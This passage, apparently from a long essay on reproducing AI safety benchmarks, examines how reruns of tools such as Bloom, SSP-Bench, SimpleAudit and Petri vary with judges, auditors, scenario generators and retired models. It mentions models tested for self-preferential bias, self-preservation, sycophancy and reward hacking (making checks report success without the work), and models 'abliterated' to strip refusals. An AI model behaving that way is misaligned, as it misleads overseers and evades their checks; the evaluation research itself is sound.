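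The flips were concentrated in ambiguous requests. Of 112 prompts that Larsen classified as asking for copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm were unstable. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they ran each of 50 Bloom scenarios five times. Scores were steady for scenarios that almost always or almost never produced the behaviour, and varied most for those in between.

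A flip on one prompt is a serious problem for someone who cites that prompt as proof that a model is safe, but it matters less for the overall score because flips in opposite directions partly cancel out. At temperature 1, an average of 94.2% of the responses to a prompt shared its most common label. This implies that randomness in the responses adds a standard error of less than one percentage point to the refusal rate on all 876 prompts, and at most about 2.6 points on a suite of 100. It is therefore not unusual for an outsider's single rerun of a 100-item test to differ from the published result by two points.

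Larsen tested only small models, so larger ones may be more consistent. His results show why a rerun shouldn't be judged by whether its text matches word for word. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave identical text across the seeds for only 17.6% of prompts, but its label changed on only 9.2%.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

Batch effects are small and mostly random, but a change to the model can move every score in the same direction. A provider might alter a hosted model's weights, its hidden instructions or the safety filter in front of it without telling anyone, and an outsider would notice only that the results had changed. Using a dated version name offers some protection, because an undated name may later point to a newer version.

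Even an announced change can be easy to miss. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, text from three existing models, Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, carries a watermark from 3 November 2026. The models kept their names. A watermark probably has little effect on whether a model refuses a harmful request, but anyone comparing scores from October and December should know about it.

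Providers can also remove settings. The version of the programming interface that Anthropic introduced on 21 October 2026 returns an error for any request that sets a temperature, whatever the model. Anyone repeating a test recorded as using temperature 0 would have to use an earlier version, and even there the newer Claude models accept only the default temperature. The record of a test should therefore include the interface version as well as the model.

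Live web sources change without any decision by the benchmark's developer. Gupta and colleagues found that Bloom's scenarios changed when the model writing them could search the web. In a test of political bias, the questions became largely neutral. A developer who saves the retrieved pages can give the generator the same material next time, although a hosted generator may still write different items from it.

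Tools that the target uses during a conversation raise a similar problem, because replies from a real search engine or a live website will change over time. Recording the replies helps only when the target makes the same request again. For example, a stored answer to "flights to Reno" is no use if the target now searches for hotels. A sandbox, which is a sealed copy of the software and its data, can also answer new requests. Bloom's tools are simulated, so there is no outside system to preserve, but their replies can differ between runs.

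### What happened to Bloom's evaluator

Model retirement is a more basic obstacle than any of these changes. Gupta and colleagues released Bloom in December 2025 and used Claude Opus 4.1 as the evaluator for its published results. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company announced the model's retirement on 5 June 2026 and withdrew it on 5 August, less than eight months after Bloom's release. Requests to the model through Anthropic's own service now return a "not found" error.

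As of early December 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists Opus 4.1 as available until 8 January 2027 on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models. New customers, including anyone who wants to check a benchmark result, can't start using it. Existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it and should expect higher prices. After January, access will require a private arrangement with the provider.

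The loss also affects Bloom's targets. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the 16 models in the published comparison, on 30 November 2026 and will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. The company acknowledges that retirement deprives researchers of models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again. Claude Opus 3 is already an exception, since according to Anthropic's retirement announcement, paying subscribers to its chat service can still use the model. But a chat service is poorly suited to a test that must set its own system prompt and run hundreds of conversations automatically.

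A checker who can't use Opus 4.1 has to replace it, and how many steps need a new model depends on what the developer saved. If the developer saved only the seed configuration, another model has to do everything, from interpreting the behaviour to scoring the conversations. If the scenarios were saved, the checker needs a new auditor and judge, and if the transcripts were saved, only a new judge. Each replacement makes the new figure less comparable with the old one.

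The effect of replacing an evaluator model is best measured before the old model is retired. Anyone who still has access to Opus 4.1 through Bedrock could run the same stored scenarios with both it and its proposed replacement. If Opus 4.1 reproduces a published rate of 12% and the replacement gives 18%, later users will know that a six-point gap may come from the change of evaluator. Correcting for that gap would be rough, since it could be larger for some targets than for others.

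For the judge alone, human labels can provide the link between old and new models. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their labels with the scores of various judge models. Opus 4.1 agreed best with the human labels, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean an identical order). Second was Sonnet 4.5, with 0.75, which Anthropic has now withdrawn from its own service too. A checker could test any new judge on the same 40 transcripts, though a sample this small would reveal only large differences.

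Larsen's study is easier to repeat because all four of its targets and its main judge have downloadable weights. AWS will stop hosting several of them in March 2027, but this will not affect anyone who has a copy. Larsen checked the main judge with a second one, Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights cannot be downloaded. Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude 3.5 Haiku two days after the date on his paper, and withdrew the model two months later.

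### The minimum record for a rerun

Since models disappear and seeds often fail, the developer has to save what the models wrote as well as the instructions for producing it. A useful record needs at least the following:

- every item exactly as the target received it, including the system prompt and any documents
- the full transcript of every conversation, with the tool calls and replies, including any that the developer left out of the score
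- the judge's instructions, its full responses, the rule for turning them into scores and the scores themselves
- the exact version of every model, with the provider, the dates of the run, the interface version and all the settings
- the generator's code, library versions, configuration and random seeds, together with copies of any retrieved documents.

If the developer runs the model on their own machines, the record should also cover the hardware and software. Larsen gives a good example of the detail needed, listing the type of chip, the versions of three pieces of software, a batch size of 32, the five random seeds and a limit of 512 tokens per response. He also notes that he left off the settings that force the software to give identical results, which helps explain why his runs at temperature 0 differed.

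The seed configurations, behaviour descriptions and example transcripts for Bloom's benchmarks are public. These are enough for someone to generate new suites with another evaluator. Checking the published scores would require all 19,200 conversations behind them (three suites of 100 for each of four behaviours and 16 models), but publishing all those conversations could spoil the test.

Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B label all 70,080 of his stored responses, then had Claude 3.5 Haiku label them again. For the target Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of prompts flipped according to the first judge and 27.3% according to the second. Both judges read the same text, so the difference of almost five points came entirely from the judging. Rerunning the targets from the same random seeds would have mixed that difference with changes in the responses. Anyone who has the stored text can still add a third judge, even though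 Anthropic has withdrawn the second.

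## Experiments that regenerate sets of prompts and compare the rankings

An outsider who can't reproduce a benchmark's exact items can still rerun its generator. The benchmark's makers can estimate in advance how much the results will change between runs by generating several suites and testing the same models on each. Deniz and colleagues, at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, did this with SSP-Bench. It contains four tests: safety (whether a model responds safely to harmful requests), over-refusal (whether it refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous), hallucination (whether it states falsehoods) and privacy (whether it reveals personal details from a document).

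### How SSP-Bench builds a suite

The privacy items come from a template. For the other three tests, a language model writes items over eight rounds. It starts with broad topics such as history or law and proposes narrower ones, and the program retrieves outside material on each. Hallucination questions, such as "In what year did the Byzantine Empire fall?", are based on Wikipedia, which also supplies the correct answers. Over-refusal questions draw on Wikipedia articles about grim subjects. For example, an article on the 1906 Atlanta massacre might lead to a question about how newspapers fuelled it. The safety test combines the database of AI incidents with existing collections of harmful requests.

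To see whether the safety prompts that passed the automatic checks were harmful, two annotators independently labelled 200 of them as safe, unsafe or borderline. They chose the same label for 93.5% of the prompts and gave opposite labels, one "safe" and the other "unsafe", to only two.

After each round, a steering panel of three small models (versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 2 to 3 billion parameters) answers the new items. If the panel's average accuracy is above a target range, the generator must write harder items in the next round, and if it is below, easier ones. The panel doesn't decide which answers are correct, and its members don't appear in the final ranking.

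A larger group of models then answers every surviving item, and a program selects the suite. To favour items that divide the models, the program gives each item a score of p(1 − p), where p is the share of these models that respond acceptably. It also favours items that are hard, unlike one another and unlike those in existing tests. For the safety suite, it kept 1,768 of 4,656 candidates. The researchers then used the finished suites to rank 24 models that were not used to build them.

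### What three runs showed

Deniz and colleagues ran the process three times for each test and compared the rankings. Their stability score, a rescaled version of Kendall's tau, is the average share of model pairs ranked in the same order in two runs, ignoring ties.

| Test | Items in the published suite | Stability | Model pairs that change order between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 5,000 | 0.978 | 2.2% |
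| Safety | 1,768 | 0.966 | 3.4% |
| Over-refusal | 684 | 0.927 | 7.3% |
| Hallucination | 1,281 | 0.868 | 13.2% |

A panel of 24 models has 276 pairs, so a stability of 0.966 means that about nine pairs change order from one run to the next. *Benchmark^2* (2026) measures stability on a different scale. It defines a stability score as the average tau between rankings from repeated samples of one benchmark's items, and treats anything above 0.7 as high. On that scale, the hallucination result would be 0.736, just above the threshold.

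The safety ranking is stable partly because the models' scores are widely spread. Their safe rates ran from 51.7% to 99.4%, while the standard error of an 80% rate on 1,768 independent items is about one point, so chance will rarely reverse the order of two models. The elaborate item selection contributed less, since stability was still 0.945 when the researchers picked items at random from the candidate pool. On the hallucination test, 13 of the 14 models in the main results scored between 85.6% and 92.9%. Models with such close scores change order easily, so the test's lower stability doesn't show that its generator is less consistent.

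The privacy result is the least informative of the four because every run uses the same kinds of document and the same six tasks. A new random seed changes only the invented personal details. The average difference in meaning between an item and its closest match in another run was 0.19 for privacy and 0.41 for safety, where 0 means no difference. In the safety test, three runs reached the topic of satire about cultures and religions. One produced a request for a comedian's routine, another a question about a meme, and the third a request for a fake headline.

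Three runs allow only three pairwise comparisons, and one team did all three runs with the same code. Each run searched its sources afresh, but runs made close together will find much the same material, while an outsider who regenerates the suite in two years may not. The runs also may not be fully independent, as the main text describes them, because an appendix describes each new run as using the record of earlier ones to avoid repetition. An outsider without that record would be following a slightly different process.

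Outsiders also need the code to run the same generator, but the paper offers its code, suites and evaluation scripts at an "Anonymized URL", a placeholder that hides the address during peer review. A reader could build something similar from the algorithm and sample instructions for the generator in the appendices.

### Changing the steering panel, the writer or the judge

A safety suite might inherit the quirks of the three small models that guide its generator. Deniz and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the suite with a stronger steering panel made up of GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. The new panel refused 76.8% of the items on average, compared with 58.6% for the old one. Yet the rankings from the two suites agreed with a tau of 0.928, or 0.964 on the stability scale, which is almost exactly the agreement between runs that used the same panel.

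The safety result is less impressive than it looks. The two suites seem to have shared many items, since the researchers could compare the panels' results on 1,626 individual prompts, and the three models in the new panel were also among the models ranked. The same experiment on hallucination avoids both problems. The two sets of questions did not overlap, tau was 0.969, and leaving out the three panel models barely changed it. Surprisingly, this is much higher than the 0.736 between ordinary runs, perhaps partly because each set contained more than 4,600 questions, over three times as many as the published suite.

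A steering panel only gives feedback, so replacing the model that writes the items is a more demanding test. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) describes a system that generates security tests for AI-written code. Its developers built 40 alternative scenarios using an entirely different set of models. Model rankings on the original and alternative scenarios had a rank correlation above 0.9. The scenarios' difficulty changed slightly, and models showed no systematic advantage on scenarios they had helped build. This is good evidence that rankings can stay largely the same when different models write the items, at least where running the code can determine whether an answer is secure.

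Deniz and colleagues rescored the safety suite with their second judge, Llama Guard 4. The two judges' rankings of the 14 models in the main results had a tau of 0.862, so rescoring changed the order of about 7% of model pairs, twice as many as regenerating the whole suite did.

### Stable rankings with unstable rates

None of this shows that a model's failure rate will stay the same. When the two judges graded the same safety responses from 20 models, the average failure rate was 24.9% according to the main judge and 4.0% according to Llama Guard 4. One reason for the gap is that Llama Guard 4 follows a fixed policy with no category for several of the harms in the suite, such as manipulation and harassment, so it tends to label those responses safe.

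The paper also gives two very different safety rates for some models. In the comparison of judges, the main judge rates 13.5% of Gemma 3 27B's responses as safe, but in the main results the figure is 85.5%. For Llama 3.3 70B the two figures are 26.3% and 51.7%, while for GPT-OSS-120B they are both 99.4%. The discrepancy matters for one of the paper's main findings, that larger Gemma 3 models are less safe, which rests on a fall from 93.8% for the smallest model to 85.5% for the largest. An outsider trying to reproduce the Gemma 3 27B result would first have to ask which figure to compare theirs with.

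The rule for selecting items can also change the failure rate. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) describe a generator that rewrites 200 harmful requests from an existing benchmark in many ways and keeps 500 of the results. Ten models failed 53.1% of the time on average when the 500 prompts were selected at random, and 81.8% of the time when the researchers selected those that had most often succeeded against four small development models.

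A high stability score does little to help an outsider check a claim that a model fails 12% of the time. The developer would need to publish the failure rate from each of several runs, along with the judge and the selection rule. For example, if those rates were 11%, 12% and 14%, an outsider who got 20% would have good reason to look for a difference in method.

### Why the fixed and generated safety rankings disagreed

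Deniz and colleagues also compared their generated tests with fixed ones, using scores from the leaderboard of aiXamine, an online service that tests language models for safety and security problems. The two safety rankings showed almost no correlation (tau = −0.016, 95% confidence interval −0.394 to 0.360). GPT-4o scored 97.3% on the fixed tests and 68.0% on the generated test. Among the 14 models in the main results, Qwen 3.5 27B rose from last place to third.

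The researchers found that differences in what the tests measured explained the difference in rankings more simply than many models having memorised the fixed tests. The fixed safety score averaged nine tests, seven of which measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, as the generated test does. The other two ran the model's output through content-moderation software, which looks for harmful language. When the researchers removed these two tests, tau rose to 0.670, with an interval from 0.478 to 0.841.

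It is less clear why the moderation tests ranked the models so differently. Deniz and colleagues suggest that models that refuse score lower because they write little for the software to assess. This is puzzling, since a plain refusal contains nothing harmful to flag. The Qwen 3.5 models responded safely to at least 98% of the generated requests but scored only about 42% on one of the moderation tests. In the privacy test, some of them wrote out their reasoning, including the personal details, before giving a final answer that withheld them. If they also wrote out their reasoning about harmful requests, the software might have flagged it even though they went on to refuse.

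The five Qwen 3.5 models account for much of the disagreement. All five were at the bottom of the fixed ranking but between third and sixth place in the generated one. In the published scores for all 24 models, tau is about −0.10, and it rises to about 0.26 when the Qwen 3.5 models are removed. For ten non-Qwen models that also appear in HELM Safety, another fixed benchmark, the agreement between the aiXamine ranking and the generated one was 0.467, even with the moderation tests included. The near-zero result therefore depends heavily on which models are included.

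Results from a small set of models can be misleading in the same way. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.02 between two agent-safety measures across 18 models. Across seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off between the two kinds of safety.

Even without the moderation tests, the fixed and generated rankings order about one pair of models in six differently, compared with one in 29 for two generated suites. Contamination of the fixed tests could explain some of this. Saturation could too, because nine of the 14 models in the main results scored between 95% and 99.3% on the fixed tests, and small errors can change the order of scores that close. The generator also selects prompts on which models differ, so the generated tests may measure different strengths from the fixed ones. The rankings alone are not enough to tell these explanations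 apart.

### Settling a dispute between two tests

A model can rank third on the fixed benchmark its developer cites and twelfth on an outsider's generated benchmark even if the fixed test hasn't leaked, because two fixed tests can disagree just as much. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares 12 models on four benchmarks that cover different kinds of risk. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match and close to 0 when they are unrelated, was only 0.10.

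Scoring is often a bigger source of disagreement than the prompts. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) combined the prompts from each of five fixed safety benchmarks with each benchmark's scoring method, giving 25 combinations. It tested 13 models and applied every scoring method to the same stored responses. The median standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 points when the scoring method changed and 9.9 points when the prompts changed. Scoring had the larger effect in only eight of the 13 models, so the researchers call this result suggestive. In one extreme case, a benchmark's prompts produced an unsafe rate of 97% with its own scoring method and about 12% with another benchmark's.

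The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places whatever the combination. Models in the middle moved the most, and one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 places. A fall from third place to twelfth in a large panel could therefore reflect a real problem or just a change of scoring rule.

The outsider can easily check whether different judges explain the disagreement by applying one judge to the responses from both tests. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports how much rankings changed in cybersecurity when researchers reran six benchmarks through a standard procedure. The correlation between the original and new rankings of ten models ranged from −0.47 to 0.73. If the two safety rankings still disagree under one judge, the outsider can compare the individual tests behind any average, as Deniz and colleagues did. Contamination becomes a plausible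 explanation only if the tests measure the same behaviour, use the same scoring and still disagree more than a pair of generated suites disagree with each other.

### The latest version or a frozen suite

The SSP-Bench team uses its generator at aiXamine. According to aiXamine's documentation, the service regenerates its safety test periodically and runs every evaluation on the latest published version. It does the same with *FactQA*, a hallucination test built from Wikipedia pages. Regular replacement gives developers less time to train their models on the current items.

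The drawback is that two models on the same leaderboard may have been tested on different suites. If one model scores 90% in March and another scores 86% in September, the September prompts may just be harder. Anyone who checks the March result in September will also get the new suite, so the check will be a regeneration even though it uses the same service.

The paper's stability scores may not apply exactly to aiXamine's tests either, because the service selects prompts using a step that the paper's formula does not include. It estimates how much each prompt would change the leaderboard and gives priority to those that separate the models better.

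Zhang and colleagues, from Microsoft and Johns Hopkins University, generate a suite once and give the same prompts to every model. This makes the comparison fairer than writing new prompts for each target, and anyone with the prompts can attempt an exact rerun. When the suite becomes too easy or leaks into training data, its makers can rerun the generator, optionally with newer development models, and freeze the result as the next version.

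The researchers tested how much such a renewal would change the ranking of ten models. The rankings from the original suite and a new suite with none of the same prompts had a tau of 0.822, so four of the 45 model pairs changed order. On the scale that Deniz and colleagues use, this is 0.911, somewhat below their safety score of 0.966. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the panels differ and many models in the frozen test failed more than 90% of the time, leaving small gaps between them.

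Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt the suite after removing all the Llama or all the Gemma models from the development group, to check whether the prompts were tailored to those families. The failure rates of four other models from the same families fell by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points. These changes are small in absolute terms, but the rate for the safest of the four fell by one-fifth, from 7.0% to 5.6%. A developer could present a change of that size as an improvement in the model if readers did not know that the suite had changed.

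The frozen suite is clearly better for checking scores until it is renewed. It allows exact reruns and paired comparisons, and a checker knows which prompts each model was given. However, developers can train on those prompts until the next renewal. A service that always uses the latest version could offer most of the same advantages by dating its releases and archiving its old suites.

### Altering existing items

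Benchmark makers can also renew a test by changing the items they already have. *SDEval* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that accept both images and text. Its generator changes the wording of a question from an existing safety benchmark, the picture that goes with it, or both. It might replace "religious group" with "faith-based organization" or redraw a photograph as a watercolour. Another model checks that the meaning hasn't changed. Because every new item has a known original, a checker can compare the two directly, which isn't possible when a generator writes items from scratch.

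The researchers altered the MLLMGuard benchmark and tested 17 models on both versions. The share of fully safe and responsible answers fell for every model, by between 3 and 18 points. GPT-4o fell from 40.4% to 24.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 56.4% to 51.9%. The ranking changed less. About 86% of model pairs keep the same order in the published scores, a tau of 0.72. An outsider using the altered test to check an original score would therefore have found a large difference even if the original was accurate.

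Wang and colleagues take the falls as a sign that models had memorised safe answers to the original items, but their own results suggest that memorisation is at most part of the explanation. For the main experiment, they chose alterations that had been especially effective at lowering safety, including a known way of getting round safety training, so the new items were also harder. In a separate trial on InternVL-Chat-V1.5, they left the picture and question unchanged and only added an instruction to answer step by step. The share of fully safe answers still fell from 40.2% to 31.0%. A memorised safe answer should still have been available for the same picture and question, so this fall probably reflects sensitivity to the instruction.

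A better test for memorisation would apply the same alterations to unpublished items that no model could have seen. If scores fell just as far, the alterations themselves would probably be the cause. A much smaller drop would make memorisation of the published items a more convincing explanation.

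## Experiments that regenerate whole conversations and change one part at a time

When two runs of a conversational test give different scores, the cause could be the scenarios, the auditor, the judge or chance. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one part and keeping the rest the same. For example, they can give several auditors the same stored scenarios, or several judges the same transcripts.

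### Bloom's tests of itself

Gupta and colleagues tested whether Bloom could detect faults they had planted, because nobody knows how often a model really encourages delusions and there was no true figure to check Bloom's rates against. They wrote ten system prompts, each telling Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 to adopt a different habit, such as flattering users or growing more cheerful as a conversation goes on. They used Bloom to run 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with the same model without the prompt, and repeated this process three times. The auditor and judge could not see the altered model's instructions.

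The altered model scored clearly higher than the ordinary one on nine of the ten habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed about as often as the altered one in the transcripts. This was a fairly easy test, because the altered models and Bloom worked from the same description of the behaviour, and a model instructed to flatter will flatter often. The result shows that Bloom can detect a large difference, but not that it can distinguish a rate of 12% from one of 20%.

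The published benchmark tests 16 models on four behaviours, with three suites of 100 conversations for each of the 64 pairings. The three suites for a pairing mostly gave similar rates. Three suites are too few to measure the spread for any one pairing, since the true standard deviation could plausibly be anything from half to six times the measured one. The 64 pairings together are better evidence that the spread is usually small. However, Claude Opus 4.1 was the evaluator in every run, so these results don't show how the rates would change with a different evaluator.

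In a separate experiment, the researchers repeated suites for three behaviours five times each. Results varied most for the self-preservation suite, which used GPT-5 as its evaluator. Inconsistent judging caused part of this variation. When the researchers had models score the same transcripts five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed a score, while GPT-5 often did.

Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human labels, but the comparison used only 40 transcripts spread over 12 behaviours, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.73 to 0.93. A judge that scored everything too high would also raise the elicitation rate without lowering the rank correlation. More reassuringly, Opus 4.1 and the human labellers agreed best about very low and very high scores. However, Opus 4.1 had an advantage over most of the other judges, because the researchers had refined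 the judging instructions partly by correcting its mistakes.

### Do Bloom's rankings survive a change of settings?

Gupta and colleagues tested how Bloom's settings affect the ranking of Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 on one behaviour, self-preferential bias. A model shows this bias if it favours itself when it should be a neutral judge, for example by choosing the abstract labelled as its own from several equally good ones. The researchers varied the number of example conversations from zero to four, the maximum conversation length from one to ten turns, and the evaluator's reasoning effort across four levels.

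They measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which can compare any number of rankings at once. To calculate it, one adds up each model's ranks across all the settings. If the settings agree, some models will have much higher totals than others, and if they disagree, the totals will be similar. For m rankings of n models,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average. If four settings all rank four models in the same order, the totals are 4, 8, 12 and 16, and their average is 10. S is then 36 + 4 + 4 + 36 = 80, and W is 1. If every model has a total of 10, W is 0. Unrelated rankings average 1/m, so with four settings chance alone gives a W of about 0.25.

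| Setting changed | Kendall's W | Probability of at least this much agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Number of example conversations | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Maximum conversation length | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Evaluator's reasoning effort | 0.38 | 0.21 |

Gupta and colleagues describe the rankings as mostly robust to the number of examples and the conversation length. But Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly every setting, and if one model always ranks last, W is at least 0.6. If the order of the other three models were random, W would average about 0.7. The values of 0.66 and 0.63 are therefore good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of the four, but almost no evidence about the order of the other three.

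The value of 0.38 is too low for Sonnet 4.5 to have ranked last at all four levels of reasoning effort, unless some models tied. This fits the researchers' statement that it ranked last in "nearly all" configurations, but not a caption saying it had the lowest rate in all of them.

In the system card for Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic had already reported that Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of the four. Gupta and colleagues tried to reproduce that result with Bloom. They supplied four example conversations in the system card's format, ran three suites of 50 for each model, and got the same ranking. A random ranking would match one time in 24.

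Anthropic was checking its own work, since it made the four models, wrote the system card and developed Bloom. The evaluator, Opus 4.1, was also one of the models being tested for favouring itself. The examples steered Bloom towards the original test, and without them Opus 4.1 wrote a different kind of scenario and found less bias. Only the order of the models can be compared with the system card, because the system card measures how much a model's preference changes when an option carries the model's name, while Bloom measures the share of conversations in which the model prefers itself.

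### Changing Bloom's auditor or scenario writer

Gupta and colleagues isolated the auditor's effect by having four auditors run the same 50 scenarios for each of three of the planted habits. Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios and judged all the transcripts. For growing cheerfulness, the altered model scored only about one point higher than the ordinary one when GPT-5 was the auditor, compared with about six points higher with the other auditors. Anyone who had used only GPT-5 as the auditor would have concluded that the altered model barely had the habit.

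The political slant of the questions also depends on which model writes the scenarios. Of four models asked to write scenarios for testing political bias, GPT-5 wrote almost entirely neutral questions, Grok 4 wrote the most with a Democratic slant, and Kimi K2 wrote the most with a conservative slant.

Some replacements make little difference. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) compared a locally run version of Gemma 4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as Bloom's evaluator and found the two interchangeable. Their scores as judges agreed closely.

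Tests of customer-service agents and other assistants have a similar problem, because a language model often plays the user. These tests measure ability rather than safety, and their results are also mixed. *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports that the average reward of one unchanged GPT-5.5 agent ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on which model played the user. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a GPT-5.5 agent's scores varied with a standard deviation of only about two points when the user model changed. The simulated user there mainly answers the agent's questions, so it may have little room to affect the outcome, whereas an auditor trying to provoke misbehaviour has much more.

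### SimpleAudit's variance shares

Researchers in Norway measured the effects of the target, auditor and judge together. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, they introduce SimpleAudit, an open-source tool for organisations that must choose between models in a language or sector with no safety benchmark. On every run, an auditor improvises a new conversation from each scenario in a fixed set, called a scenario pack. A judge grades each conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4 (a pass). The tool converts the average grade to a score out of 100, where higher is safer.

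The targets were three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, each in an ordinary version and an "abliterated" one, modified to remove the tendency to refuse. Four sizes of Qwen3.5 served as auditor and judge, and neither was smaller than the target. The researchers ran every combination ten times on eight Norwegian scenarios. With the two largest auditors and judges, a run of an ordinary model scored higher than a run of its abliterated version at least 89% of the time.

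The researchers then estimated how much each part affected the scores using partial eta-squared, which divides the variation due to one part by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. It was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These figures aren't shares of the total variation, and they add up to more than 1 because each has a different denominator. As shares of the total, they correspond to roughly 38% for the target, 14% for the auditor and 12% for the judge, with 36% unexplained. The auditor and judge together therefore accounted for about two-thirds as much variation as the target.

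The auditor and judge had more influence when the researchers left out the abliterated models and compared only ordinary ones, as someone choosing a model usually would. The three figures were then 0.86, 0.73 and 0.69. The target accounted for roughly half of all the variation, and the auditor and judge together for about 40%.

### How many runs are enough?

The researchers compared averages of fewer runs with the average of all ten to see how many runs a stable score needs. For the ordinary models, the typical gap fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 points with nine. They concluded that ten runs bring scores within about one point.

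This overstates the precision, because the nine runs are part of the ten. The average of nine runs is always one-ninth as far from the average of all ten as the missing run is, so the gap had to fall ninefold, from 8.3 to 0.9, whatever the data. A ten-run score for a single scenario would typically differ by nearly three points from the average of an unlimited number of runs. Averaging over a whole pack of scenarios reduces this error, so ten runs may still be enough to detect the gaps of 5 to 20 points that interest the researchers, but they don't show that a one-point gap is meaningful.

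### The same checks on Petri

The SimpleAudit researchers also ran Petri on the same scenarios and models. Petri's judge scores each conversation on 38 dimensions. The overall "concerning" score passed all the checks. It separated ordinary models from abliterated ones almost perfectly, depended more on the target than on the auditor or judge, and stabilized over ten runs.

Other dimensions failed. The score for unprompted bizarre behaviour depended mainly on the target, but it did not reliably separate the ordinary models from the abliterated ones. The "admirable" score depended on the judge at least as much as on the target. Thirteen dimensions never appeared, and eight more appeared in fewer than 5% of conversations. These dimensions might be useful with other scenarios, since eight situations from Norwegian public life are unlikely to bring out every kind of misbehaviour. But a good result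 for one Petri dimension is not evidence for the other 37. Chen and colleagues, who compared ways of cleaning training data, used the "concerning" score, which is at least among the better tested ones.

### Why judge differences largely cancel and auditor differences do not

A judge reads a conversation that has already ended. If one judge gives model A 80 points and model B 60, a judge who is ten points stricter gives them 70 and 50, and the gap is still 20. In the SimpleAudit experiments, the more capable judges often disagreed about exact grades, but usually by only one step, and they rarely disagreed about which failures were severe. Of the failures that GPT-5 rated severe, the two largest Qwen judges missed about 10% and the smallest missed 44%. GPT-5 missed 4% when it judged the same transcripts again.

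An auditor changes what the target says, and targets react differently to pressure. Targets A and B might score 80 and 60 with a gentle auditor but 35 and 30 with a forceful one. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, and no adjustment to the scores can restore it. Something like this happened when the SimpleAudit researchers used GPT-5 as the auditor. The differences between the ordinary models' scores almost disappeared. If the auditor is too weak, every model does well. The researchers therefore recommend choosing an auditor about as capable as the targets.

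The judge's effect cancels only if the judge treats both models alike. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, every judge favoured answers from its own model. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, reports no strong pattern of this kind. Its comparisons between models were stable under different grading methods, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. The SimpleAudit researchers did not measure how much of their judge effect would cancel. An outsider can measure this by rescoring the same transcripts with a judge from a company that made neither model.

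Favouritism by an auditor is harder to find. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), researchers made a simulated user give more favourable feedback to one chosen agent. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but all four existing sets of checks for simulated users missed the favouritism.

### The claim contract

Because each part can change the result, the SimpleAudit researchers attach a "claim contract" to every score. It lists the scenario pack, scoring instructions, auditor, judge, number of turns, sampling settings and number of runs. A score applies only to that exact combination, so changing any part creates a new instrument whose scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

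The contract also limits what a user can claim. With everything fixed, the user can say that one model scored higher than another, that the difference was concentrated in certain categories, or that the rates of critical failure fell on either side of a chosen threshold. The user can't conclude from the scores that a model is safe in general, that the test covered every hazard, or that the model complies with the law.

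In one example, a Norwegian public body is choosing between two families of models, Borealis and Gemma 3. On a pack of 36 scenarios, the largest Borealis model scored 43.7 out of 100 and the largest Gemma model scored 37.6. Under the contract, the public body can say that Borealis did better on this test but not that it is safe, and such a low score would hardly suggest that it is. Borealis also had more critical failures than Gemma in the language category at three of the four sizes, which the overall comparison doesn't show.

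Replacing the scenario pack can reverse a ranking. In another experiment by the team, Gemma 3 12B averaged 38 points on Norwegian packs and Qwen3.5 4B 23. On English packs, Gemma averaged 24 and Qwen 68. The packs differed in subject as well as language, but the same auditing method supported opposite conclusions about which model was safer.

By this standard, replacing the retired evaluator, Opus 4.1, makes Bloom a new instrument. The software has also changed. Meridian Labs now documents a version with initialization, understanding, ideation and evaluation stages, whereas the original had separate stages for running and judging conversations.

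The contract requires someone to test a claim again when a part changes, even though the researchers' own results suggest that one capable judge can often replace another without changing the order of models. A changed part doesn't imply that the claim fails, and if the ranking stays the same with a new auditor, that is stronger evidence than another run with the old one.

### What happens when the auditor gets something to read

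A small change to the auditor's reading material can greatly change a score, even with the same models in every role. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to audit AI coding agents for reward hacking, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests hidden among ordinary tasks. Reward hacking is making a project's checks report success without doing the work. Sycophancy here means endorsing a faulty code change under pressure from the user.

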